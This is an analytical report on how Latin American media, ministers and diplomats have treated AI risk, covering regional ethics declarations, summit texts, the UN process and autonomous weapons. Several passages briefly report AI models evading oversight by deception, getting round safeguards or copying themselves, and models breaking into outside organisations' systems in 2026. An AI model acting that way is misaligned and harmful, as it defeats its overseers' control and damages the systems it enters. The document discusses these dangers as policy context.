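None of the twelve pieces argues in detail that the danger is unreal. Pestana comes closest, but he relies on ridicule. He is glad that AI's creators show a fear and scruple that Oppenheimer lacked. He remarks that they want to suspend science for six months just when a University of California study has found that ChatGPT answers medical questions better than doctors do. He jokes that such caution even prevents tragedies like the suicide of the Brazilian aviation pioneer Alberto Santos Dumont, which many Brazilians attribute to despair at the use of aircraft in war.

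The remark about Oppenheimer is unfair, because in 1949 he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The medical example is better, since delaying a useful technology deprives people of its benefits. But patients and doctors could have kept using ChatGPT throughout the proposed pause, which would have applied only to training stronger systems.

Cuevas Molina, a Guatemalan writer who teaches in Costa Rica, gives a more serious reason for doubt in an essay about the extinction warnings. He looked for the dangers and found little. He writes that even the European scientists consulted by the Spanish newspaper El País had no clear idea of what would go wrong. Some imagined an AI that would judge humans harmful to life on Earth and exterminate them as if they were a virus. Others feared that people would use AI to spread falsehoods and set off catastrophic social unrest. He calls all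 of this speculation, though he concedes that it builds on existing trends.

Cuevas Molina himself worries that AI belongs to large private corporations that put profit first, like the companies he blames for the environmental crisis. This criticism of the industry also supports the warning, because a company under pressure to make money is more likely to release a system before anyone knows how to control it.

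Criticism of the warnings also reached the region in translation, and Brazilian readers could follow the debate through foreign commentators alone. The Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, at a Jesuit university in southern Brazil, republished a story from El País (2023) on the extinction statement. It also carried a report by Nakagawa (2023) on the American theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the pause letter understated the danger and wanted to shut everything down. On 3 April it published a translated reply to the letter from DAIR (2023), an American research institute whose staff agreed with several of the recommendations but thought fearmongering overshadowed them.

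### What researchers have counted

Content analyses give a better idea of how much coverage the press gave to AI catastrophe. For *Encuadres en la cobertura sobre IA en Argentina*, Azzara (2023) collected 20 items from each of five popular Argentine sites: Infobae, TN, Clarín, La Nación and A24. The sites had listed these items among their most relevant in June 2023. The items were published between 22 February and 17 June, a period that includes both warnings. Twenty-three were wholly about how AI would shape humanity's future, and 16 of those were bleak. But the outlook across all 100 items was mostly favourable, and more than half covered uses of AI in work and production. Sites personalise such lists, so another researcher could not easily assemble the same 100.

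*Otra máquina le ganó al hombre* (2024), another study of five Argentine digital outlets, also found mostly favourable coverage and a bias towards business sources. The outlets covered AI in similar ways even though they disagreed about much else. The main hope they reported was convenience, and the main fear was obsolescence, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a machine takeover.

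Ribeiro measured how much of the generative AI coverage in two Brazilian newspapers came from abroad. She examined 76 items in Folha and 72 in O Globo, published between December 2022 and June 2023, and excluded opinion pieces. Folha produced 52.6% of its items itself and took the rest from outlets such as the *Financial Times*, the BBC and the *New York Times*. O Globo wrote 26.4% alone and another 15.3% with foreign agencies, while Bloomberg supplied 37.5%. O Globo ran 90.3% of its items in the economics section.

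Her list also shows that a newspaper's own story could be more alarming than its evidence. On 11 April 2023, Folha said in a headline that specialists thought AI had the same catastrophic potential as nuclear war, but the subheading attributed the fear of disaster to a third of researchers.

The largest analysis with published results is Hernandes and Corsi's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024). They found 7,514 articles mentioning AI in 13 Brazilian outlets between July 2023 and February 2024, and kept the 3,560 in which AI was central. Software grouped these into topics by which words tended to occur together, and the researchers then read the ten most typical articles in each topic.

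Economic stories made up 44% of the total. The biggest topic, with 1,089 articles, was AI at work, and it was more about using AI than about losing jobs to it. Social questions, mainly deepfakes and elections, made up 26%, and new products 23%. No topic was specifically about extinction or loss of control, although a second sorting produced a group of 188 articles on regulation and international affairs, with "risks" and "security" among the typical words.

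Many present harms also received little attention. Racism came up only 52 times in the 3,560 articles, mostly in reports on electoral rules. The outlets largely overlooked surveillance, even though facial recognition has spread in Brazilian policing.

These figures count against the displacement claim, at least for the Brazilian press, because talk of extinction can hardly have crowded out coverage of algorithmic racism if neither got much space. Product news is more likely to have done so. On the busiest day, 13 July 2023, 19 of the 53 articles covered the Brazilian launch of Google's chatbot Bard. But the study begins a month after the extinction statement, so it misses the weeks when warnings of catastrophe were most in the news. Sorting articles by topic can also hide a theme mentioned briefly in many stories about OpenAI or regulation.

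Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026), in *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, examined 104 articles that Folha and O Globo published in January 2024. They judged the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion or encouragement to debate. The media study in the regional AI index, ILIA (2023), gathered 17,384 articles from across the region that mentioned AI or machine learning up to May 2023. Anyone with access to them could count how many reported the pause letter and how many of those quoted a Latin American.

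### After 2023

At least one of these outlets, La Nación, later published a very different warning. In October 2024 it ran *IA y derechos humanos*, a column by the Latin American director of Luminate, a foundation set up by the American billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Like the 2023 columnist, she cites the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. El Cronista had quoted him in May 2023 saying that humanity might not survive AI, but she applies his warning about AI's totalitarian potential to Latin America. She fears that governments in countries with an authoritarian past could use AI to persecute opponents, and reports that fake sexual videos were hurting women candidates in Brazil's municipal elections. She argues that European rules concentrate on mitigating risk and that Latin America should promote rights instead.

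El Cronista's interview with Paola Ricaurte the same year was also about inequality. But newspapers publish writers with different views, so two pieces are weak evidence of a change in tone.

Some interest in the older warnings remains. Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, an undated Colombian essay, takes Hinton and Bengio seriously but is mainly about meaning. It asks what happens to a civilisation that no longer feels indispensable for the intellectual tasks on which it based its prestige, and expresses the fear that people freed from work will feel irrelevant.

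It is unclear how the outlets that covered the 2023 letter and statement reported on the October 2025 statement, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. It is also unclear how they covered the 2026 incidents in which models entered real organisations' systems, so there is no sound basis for saying that the tone changed after 2024. The incidents would be the better test because they gave reporters events to investigate as well as famous names to quote. An editor in Bogotá, for example, could have run the agency story or asked a local security researcher whether Colombian hospitals were exposed.

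## Ministerial declarations on AI ethics

Latin American ministers adopted four joint statements on AI between October 2023 and June 2026, in Santiago, Cartagena, Montevideo and Santo Domingo. Their official subject is "AI ethics", which in these statements means protecting human rights, equality and the environment when people build and use AI. While the ministers were preparing them, newspapers were reporting warnings from Musk and Hinton about quite different dangers.

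### The UNESCO frame

The ministers took this approach from the non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its principles include proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. UNESCO also offers the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which governments use to examine their own laws, skills and infrastructure, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, which public bodies use to examine particular AI projects.

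UNESCO and the development bank CAF share the cost of the ministers' meetings and the technical work. CAF plans to put more than $12 billion over five years into projects with a substantial digital component, according to Diario Libre's *CAF anuncia financiamiento de US$12,000 millones para transformación digital en América Latina* (2026), though only part of that concerns AI.

People working on frontier safety share the ministers' principles of safety and human oversight, but they worry mostly about engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and loss of control. They address the few companies that train the most capable models, whereas the ministers mainly address governments, as regulators and buyers of AI. Frontier-safety evaluations assess models, while UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) assesses countries and its Ethical Impact Assessment assesses projects.

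If Paraguay's health ministry wanted a chatbot built on an American model, an impact assessment might reveal that the chatbot misunderstands patients who mix Spanish and Guaraní. It would probably not reveal that the underlying model can break into hospital networks. A frontier-safety test might detect that ability but miss the language problem.

UNESCO also has little power over the companies that build such models. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

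### Four declarations

The first Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, a summit of ministers and senior officials, met in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023. The participants named risks to human rights, work, privacy and democracy, and warned that AI could deepen discrimination and widen gaps within and between countries. In footnotes, they credited UNESCO for their main list of principles and the region's researchers for other passages. They set up a working group, led at first by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region.

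The ministers came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when they wrote that many future scenarios are still unimagined, and that governments must anticipate them with the best available evidence and inform the public. An official worried about loss of control over AI could cite this passage, but it does not mention that danger.

Colombia's government hosted a separate summit in Cartagena in August 2024. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) lists 17 participants, including Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and the Caribbean island of Curaçao, but not Mexico. The OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, treats all 17 as signatories. Cuba entered a reservation about a paragraph thanking international organisations, because some of them do not represent every country in the region.

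The Cartagena text is mostly about growth, education and public services. The dangers it covers are bias, discrimination and the region's shortages of talent, data and infrastructure. The governments promised to exchange good practice on building general-purpose and advanced models in Spanish and Portuguese, but did not discuss the dangers of such models.

Ministers from the original series of summits met again in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024, with 20 countries present, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024). Their *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) refers to "current and potential" risks without listing them. The more detailed *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) has five lines of action and eleven products, most due within 12 months. The products include a method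 for drafting AI regulation, workshops for government leaders, and studies of AI's environmental risks and of racism in its use for public security.

The roadmap cites an OECD estimate that automation threatens more than 25% of the region's jobs, compared with an average of 14% in OECD countries. The estimate dates from 2020, before employers had tools like ChatGPT. The roadmap describes advanced models as heavy users of electricity and as a reason to acquire more computing power.

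More than 20 countries took part in the third summit in the series, held in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. According to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), the ministers kept the same five lines of action and gave themselves another 12 months. They singled out disinformation, unequal access to technology and environmental damage. Their plans include a regional group of disinformation specialists, a guide for responding quickly to disinformation incidents, an online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure.

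The table compares the four texts. The last column follows the OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo declaration.

| | Santiago, 2023 | Cartagena, 2024 | Montevideo, 2024 | Santo Domingo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | No list in the text | 17 named | No list; 20 attended | More than 20 |
| Catastrophic risk | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Loss of control | None found, though human oversight is a principle | None found | None found | None found |
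| Frontier models | None found | Advanced models as something to build | In the roadmap, as users of power and computing | None found |
| Sovereignty | "Autonomy and independence" | None found | "Digital sovereignty", once | None found |

### What governments carried out

The working group's leadership has passed from Chile to Uruguay and, for 2026–2027, to the Dominican Republic, as DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported. The intergovernmental council does not seem to exist. In Montevideo the ministers dropped any mention of it and made the working group a permanent forum.

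They also promised to meet every year. Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) announced the third summit for 2 and 3 October 2025. The summit took place almost nine months later than planned, so the 12-month roadmap had to last nearly 21 months.

In Santo Domingo, the ministers credited that roadmap with progress on regional instruments, but it is unclear how many of the eleven products governments completed. It is also unclear whether anyone has finished the study of racism in public security, which would be especially useful because São Paulo's figures are too incomplete to measure racial bias.

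The clearest progress is in national assessments. Globethics lists 14 countries and territories in the region that have completed UNESCO's RAM, eight of which published their reports after April 2025. A published report does not show that officials have corrected any of the weaknesses they examined. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work in the region, says in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* that what matters most is how many countries turn their commitments into public policies.

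During its own summit, the Dominican Republic said it would soon approve, by decree, an ethics code for public bodies that develop, buy or use AI, Fernández (2026) reported in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética*. The code could improve a welfare office's AI purchases, but it would not cover private employers or foreign developers.

Cartagena's results are harder to judge because most of its commitments are to exchange knowledge. Latam-GPT fits the aim of building models in the region's languages, but CENIA had started work on it before the summit.

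### How sovereignty came and went

The English version of the *Montevideo Declaration* (2024) describes the ministers' roadmap as an instrument to "strengthen the digital sovereignty of our region". The phrase appears once, in the preamble, and the roadmap itself does not contain the word "sovereignty". The roadmap's closest measure is a study of the region's demand for high-performance computing, which could be a first step towards buying shared computers but does not give any government more control over technology.

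Lecumberry was probably right that the Santo Domingo agreement omits the word "sovereignty". The word is also missing from the OECD's summary, though a summary might leave it out even if the agreement used it. Either way, the practical difference from Montevideo seems small, since both roadmaps offer studies of infrastructure but no money for computers.

In early November 2026, Ibero-American ministers (from Latin America, Spain and Portugal) agreed in Madrid to create a voluntary AI alliance to strengthen digital and cultural sovereignty. According to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026), members will cooperate on data, language models and access to computing power, but will not necessarily build new regional infrastructure. Each country will decide which data to share and on what terms. The accompanying declaration keeps the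 language of AI ethics, promising to put people at the centre and respect human rights.

Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported that Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the Madrid agreement. Both had taken part in Cartagena, where governments had promised little more than to exchange ideas. A month after Madrid, 24 countries approved a regional digital agenda in São Paulo. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) presented the agenda as a step towards sovereignty, though that word may be the newspaper's own.

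### Seven red lines

Civil-society and academic organisations went further than the ministers in the position paper that Globethics coordinated for the UN dialogue of July 2026. Thirty organisations contributed and 18 endorsed the final version, among them CENIA, Universidad Austral in Argentina and the Kichwa Institute in Ecuador. They called for a ban, with no exceptions, on:

1. lethal autonomous weapons;
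2. mass biometric surveillance and remote biometric identification in public spaces;
3. social scoring, in which an authority rates people's general conduct;
4. predictive policing based on profiles;
5. biometric sorting of people by race, gender, sexual orientation, beliefs, health or other protected categories;
6. emotion recognition and psychological inference in employment, education, migration and law enforcement;
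7. systems that decide matters such as credit, jobs, benefits or court cases without meaningful human oversight, transparency or a way to appeal.

The ban on biometric identification would end São Paulo's Smart Sampa programme, including its searches for missing people. The organisations justify their red lines by saying that these systems are inherently harmful and that no technical safeguard can remove the harm. This justification does not fit the last item, because they would accept such a system if it had human oversight and a right of appeal.

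Loss of control is not among the seven items on the list. One reason may be that the seven are things a government or company chooses to deploy, so a law can forbid them. Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI system, so a ban would have to apply to something that happens earlier. Such a ban is possible. For example, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

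The organisations write that the region gives priority to harms that have already materialised, "without neglecting the emerging risks of frontier models and agentic systems" (the latter carry out tasks with little human intervention). They argue that effort should go first to the people AI is already hurting. They also ask for accountability rules suited to these systems and to dual-use risks, which arise from technology that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

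Several of the organisations' other proposals would also help with catastrophic risk. The organisations want regional laboratories that can test AI systems independently, so that governments need not rely on developers' assessments of their own products. These laboratories would cooperate with the international network of AI safety institutes. The organisations also want a power to suspend or withdraw systems that violate rights. But the only recommendation specifically about the risks of frontier and agentic systems is one sentence long, and it doesn't specify which capabilities to test for or what threshold would trigger action.

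### Priority or borrowed template?

The ministers do not explain why the Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo declarations omit catastrophic risks. The omission may be deliberate, since the ministers can regulate how hospitals use AI but not how foreign laboratories train it. They probably knew of the warnings, because the Santiago summit took place almost five months after the extinction statement and ended eight days before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park began.

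The ministers may also have inherited the omission from the Recommendation they built on, which predates ChatGPT. UNESCO and CAF, the working group's technical secretariat, helped them apply it. The five lines of action stayed the same from 2024 to 2026, although AI changed a great deal. Burbano told *SciDev.Net* that countries often adopt technology faster than their institutions can regulate it. The first roadmap's workshops were meant to help leaders understand AI well enough to make decisions about it, which suggests that many did not yet.

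The ministers added to what they took from UNESCO. They included the researchers' complaint about supplying raw data, and they commissioned work on racism in policing and on supercomputers. UNESCO's principles of safety and human oversight would also have given them room to discuss loss of control. At least some governments have technical staff. Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, employs specialists and helped to organise the Montevideo summit.

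The need for consensus is probably another reason the ministers did not mention frontier risks. Governments as far apart politically as Cuba's and Argentina's took part in Cartagena, and a text that both can accept will leave out most contentious subjects. The civil-society organisations, which did mention frontier risks, did not need any government's agreement.

The organisations' paper names the frontier risks and explains why other harms come first. The ministers seem more likely to have inherited an agenda that left those risks out, since officials who had considered catastrophic risk and ranked it low would probably have asked somebody to keep watching it. The first roadmap includes studies of racism, environmental damage and computing needs, but none of what a frontier model could do to the region's hospitals or power grids, although such a study would have cost about as much as any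 of the others. The OECD's summary of the second roadmap does not mention one either.

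## Latin American governments at the AI summits and the UN

Chile hosted a summit of regional ministers that ended on 24 October 2023 with a declaration that did not mention catastrophic risk from AI. Eight days later, at Bletchley Park in England, Chile's government agreed to a declaration that included this risk. Over the next three years, more Latin American governments joined the declarations of the international AI summits, but the declarations largely stopped mentioning catastrophic risk. Two small Central American countries that missed the early summits took leading roles at the United Nations.

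### Who joined which text

The table shows the Latin American governments behind each summit's main text. The percentages leave out the European Union and other organisations.

| Summit | Countries taking part | Latin American countries on the text | Share of countries on the text | Severe or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Brazil, Chile | 7% | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
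| Seoul ministers' session, May 2024 | 27 signatories, plus China | Chile, Mexico | 7% | Severe risks, including models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 100 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | 7% | Only praise for the work of Bletchley and Seoul |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru | 11% | None, though it mentions "potential security aspects" |

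The Paris names come from the 11 February version of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The New Delhi names come from the list India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, which also includes Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago.

"Signing" describes some of these endorsements only loosely. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists "countries represented" rather than signatories, although its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending agreed to the declaration. Governments could join the New Delhi declaration after the summit. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reported 88 endorsements by countries and organisations on 21 February.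 Costa Rica and Guatemala added their names in the next three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

### What Brazil and Chile accepted at Bletchley

The governments at Bletchley agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and problems of control as possible causes, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that issues such as fairness, bias, privacy and data protection also needed urgent attention.

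As with the researchers' declaration, a government's agreement to a text is weak evidence of what its officials believe. A minister can accept that a catastrophe is possible and still think the chance is one in a million. Governments also join declarations to stay on good terms with the host, and the Bletchley Declaration required almost nothing of Brazil and Chile. Chile's two declarations that autumn differed because UNESCO had provided the framework for one and the British government had chosen the subject of the other. Chilean officials are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI in the eight days between them. Money, staff and laws would be better evidence, and Brazil's plans for its own safety institute count for more than its endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration.

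### Seoul without Brazil

The following May, Chile and Mexico signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes loss of control in more detail. The signatories recognised that a model might be able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. They also named AI help with chemical and biological weapons as a severe risk. No Latin American government seems to have accepted a fuller description of the danger in any other international text.

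The statement required little of Chile or Mexico. Ministers promised to promote outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own jurisdictions, but neither country has any such models. They also hoped to propose thresholds before the Paris summit for when a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards, but the Paris statement contains none. The most useful passage for the region in the ministers' statement may be a clause on the need for tests that account for cultural and linguistic diversity.

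Brazil has given no public reason for its absence from the Seoul text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories and notes that China took part in person, but does not mention Brazil. It seems unlikely that Brazil objected in principle to discussing catastrophe, since it had accepted the Bletchley language six months earlier. It was chairing the G20 that year and may have preferred to focus on that, or it may not have sent a minister to Seoul.

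### Lula in New Delhi

Rafael Zanatta, co-director of the Brazilian digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, described the summits as a kind of "diplomatic fair". They have no permanent institution, so each host is largely free to choose the themes. This freedom gave Brazilians reason for hope when India's turn to host came. In *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026*, written before the event, Zanatta (2025) expected India to move attention from existential risk to development, work and public services, and to speak for developing countries.

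Brazil chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in 2025. That July, the group's leaders met in Rio de Janeiro and signed a declaration on AI that called on the UN to lead the writing of global rules. *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* (D'Auria) reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the leaders that AI must not be a privilege for the few or a tool of manipulation for millionaires.

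Lula took the same message to New Delhi on 19 February 2026. The Brazilian presidency put his best-known line in its headline: "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination" (Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026)). He complained that a few conglomerates were appropriating data from citizens, companies and public bodies without giving an equivalent return to the countries it came from. His complaint is close to the critique of data colonialism, though he spoke as the head of a state that wanted a share of the income. According to LatestLY's *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI governance at India summit*, he also described algorithms as part of a structure of power rather than neutral code.

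The dangers Lula listed were mostly present ones, including hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and the murder of women. He wanted the UN to lead AI governance. He mentioned a Chinese plan for an international AI organisation and a partnership that had grown out of the G7, but argued that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations" (ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*). He is right about universality, since every country has a vote in the General Assembly, whereas Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley. But including every country also makes decisions slow, and it doesn't give anyone access to the models on companies' computers.

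The summit's declaration did not adopt his remedy. Dias (2026) pointed out in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that the declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism, meaning rule-making among governments. It calls instead for "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies take part alongside states. Dias cited a report on the website CircleID that Lula had been reluctant to endorse the text, though he eventually did. If the report is right, Brazil's name on the New Delhi list is even weaker evidence of agreement than its name on the Bletchley list.

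The Chile-based organisation Derechos Digitales (2026) was more favourable, and welcomed the text's references to national sovereignty and to multilateral processes already under way. The text does mention sovereignty, but its closest reference to multilateral processes is a phrase about complementing "existing international and other initiatives", which could equally refer to an industry scheme.

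Brazil got less from the New Delhi text than from the Paris statement a year earlier. The Paris statement, which Brazil signed, repeated a commitment to set up a global dialogue and a scientific panel at the UN. The United States and Britain refused to sign it (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*), and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text, which did not mention the UN. The American government has opposed a leading role for the UN, so the UN was probably left out partly to win American support. Lula did not get to choose between a vague text with universal support and a clearer one without American support.

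Dias also blames India's own aims. Zanatta, who attended, told her that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had spent the previous year on an industrial policy of minerals, chips, data centres and training that suited the United States. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the supply of materials and parts for AI that did not include Brazil. Brazil had its own reasons to be polite to the companies. After his speech, Lula met Sundar Pichai, head of Google, and talked about attracting data centres to Brazil. A government can buy a company's services and still want rules for it, but a government looking for investment has less room to press for strict ones.

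Brazil is missing from the Seoul text, but Lula has since spoken about loss of control far more bluntly than the Seoul ministers did. At a fertiliser plant in Três Lagoas on 25 June 2026, he called AI a "monster" that would escape human knowledge and regulate itself, and said the day when it no longer needed people was not far off (Emilio (2026), in *Lula alerta para risco da IA*). Humans, he said, would then be losing control of something they had created. He offered this as an intuition, without an argument, and the remark is not a policy. He made it almost a month before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. No diplomat had negotiated the wording, and he apparently believes a stronger version of what the Seoul text says.

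Argentina has followed a different course under President Javier Milei. The Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the country was the only G20 member not to sign a parliamentary declaration on AI in 2024. Argentina is not on the Paris or New Delhi lists either. El Cronista's *Argentina explora un papel más desafiante en las negociaciones internacionales* links similar behaviour in climate talks to Milei's closeness to Donald Trump, but that cannot fully explain Argentina's position on AI, because Trump's government endorsed the New Delhi text.

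### The panel and the Dialogue

The UN track began with the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement in which governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on how both would work, and the General Assembly adopted the result in August 2025. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules. The panel reviews evidence, and the dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society to compare approaches.

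The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in every region. They serve as individuals, so Latin American members do not represent their governments. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, so Latin American governments did not act as a single bloc. Days later, the United States and Paraguay both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Unlike Paraguay's government, the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC supported the UN process. It had hoped the summit would tie itself more closely to that process, and in *AI Impact Summit 2026* it still expressed some hope for the panel and the Dialogue.

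The UN may not offer an alternative to frontier safety. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chairs its AI panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A week before the UN's Global Dialogue, the panel warned in its preliminary report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with language similar to that of the Bletchley summit, saying the question was whether people could control AI together or would let it control them (United Nations' *La ONU inaugura el Diálogo Global con un llamamiento urgente* (2026)).

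El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, chaired the Dialogue with her Estonian counterpart. She said its credibility came from an open process with many participants, and that every voice and contribution would define its success. The UN's announcement quotes no other Latin American official. López was speaking as a chair, whose job is to keep 193 governments involved, so her words are weak evidence of what El Salvador wants from AI policy.

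The UN received over 1,500 written contributions in six months of consultations, and found that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The UN's announcement does not separate Latin American governments from the rest, but they probably also put capacity-building first, since the region's ministers and ECLAC ask for it more often than anything else.

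That result counts against the view that rich countries care about safety and poor ones about capacity. In these contributions, governments differed from everybody else. The result doesn't show that Latin American civil society fears an AI takeover, because "safety" in a UN consultation can cover anything from biased hiring systems to engineered viruses. The paper by 30 regional organisations, for instance, was mainly about harms that have already happened. Still, officials who tell the UN that their people want computers before safeguards should check whether this is true.

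### Autonomous weapons

Latin American governments have led on one AI danger, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that searches an area and destroys whatever its software classifies as an enemy vehicle is autonomous in this sense, but one that a soldier steers by video is not. Autonomous weapons could kill civilians by mistake, and a swarm of them could let a small group kill on a scale that now requires an army. Many people who fear other catastrophes from AI also fear this one. The Future of Life Institute, for example, published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, eight years before the pause letter.

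The AI summits avoided the subject of autonomous weapons. The participants in Paris explained in a footnote to their statement that they, like the earlier summits, were dealing only with civil uses of AI. The UN panel and Dialogue are also limited to civil uses. Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a decision that everyone else supports.

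In 2018, Brazil and Chile joined Austria in proposing negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but failed to get consensus. Costa Rica then organized a regional meeting, where no outside power could block an agreement. It invited the governments of Latin America and the Caribbean to the town of Belén in February 2023, and more than 30 of them endorsed the Belén Communiqué, calling for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. They wanted to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which means that a person must understand what a weapon will do and be able to stop it.

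The communiqué gave the region a common position a month before the pause letter. Later that year a mostly Latin American group of states, including Argentina, Colombia and Costa Rica, submitted a draft protocol in Geneva, where a Brazilian diplomat was chairing the expert talks. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. Latin America shares the credit with Austria, which drafted the resolution, and with the International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which had done much of the preparatory work. But a proposal with some 30 votes from the region behind it is hard to dismiss as a purely European concern.

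Even Milei's government has kept part of this position. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Argentina called meaningful human control an "essential operational and normative condition" for military AI. But the submission referred to shared norms for responsible use, which are weaker than the treaty Argentina had helped draft.

The talks in Geneva began in 2014. In 2023 governments asked an expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding instrument, and the region does not yet have the commitment it asked for in Belén.

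Latin America's record on nuclear weapons suggests two ways that efforts to regulate autonomous weapons could go. In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, the region's governments banned nuclear weapons from their territory, and all five recognised nuclear powers later promised not to use such weapons against them. Costa Rica's ambassador, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over the negotiation of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons everywhere. No nuclear-armed country has joined that treaty, which would require it to disarm rather than just leave one region alone. Rules on autonomous weapons would require armies to give up more than Tlatelolco did but less than the 2017 treaty does, since few depend on fully autonomous weapons yet, though several are building them quickly.

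Latin American governments can lead more easily on weapons than on frontier models, because armies are state bodies and a treaty can forbid states to deploy a weapon. The region's diplomats know this kind of law well, and a ban would do little to restrict their own armed forces. There is not yet a comparable legal tradition for controlling which models a private company may train.

### Has the region a voice?

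People who complain that Latin America has no voice in AI governance can mean that its governments lack a seat, bargaining power, or influence. A government with a seat can speak. If others want its signature, it can refuse to sign or bargain over signing. Influence is harder to get, because the text has to be different from what it would have been without that government.

The complaint that Latin America lacks seats in these discussions is now mostly wrong at the UN, though it was nearly right at the early summits. Only two of the more than thirty countries in Latin America and the Caribbean took part at Bletchley, but Brazil, Chile and Mexico each nominated an expert to advise on the International AI Safety Report, the review of evidence that the Bletchley governments commissioned. Latin Americans are still missing from some less visible events. Zanatta describes a panel called "AI Safety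 in the Global South" at a preparatory event in New Delhi in November 2025. The speakers he lists came from African and Asian organisations and from OpenAI, and none came from a Latin American organisation.

Signatures on summit texts are common, and the ten Latin American governments that signed in New Delhi gained very little by it. They could have bargained harder by jointly refusing to sign until the text named the UN, but they would first have needed a common position, as they had on weapons. Chile and Mexico may also have wanted different things from India than Brazil did. Citizens had even less influence than governments. TEDIC found few formal ways for civil society to affect the final text, and Dias cites the Indian lawyer Apar Gupta's complaint that the summit gave multinational companies the same standing as governments.

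Influence has gone to countries that took on the work of drafting and chairing. Costa Rica helped design the UN's new bodies despite being missing from the first three summit texts, and El Salvador, which is missing from all four, chaired the first Dialogue. Brazil shaped the BRICS text as host but failed to shape the text of India's summit, where it was a guest. This work requires a few diplomats who know the subject and stay on it for years, not a frontier model or a supercomputer. A government can fund such a team cheaply, but can also easily cut it.

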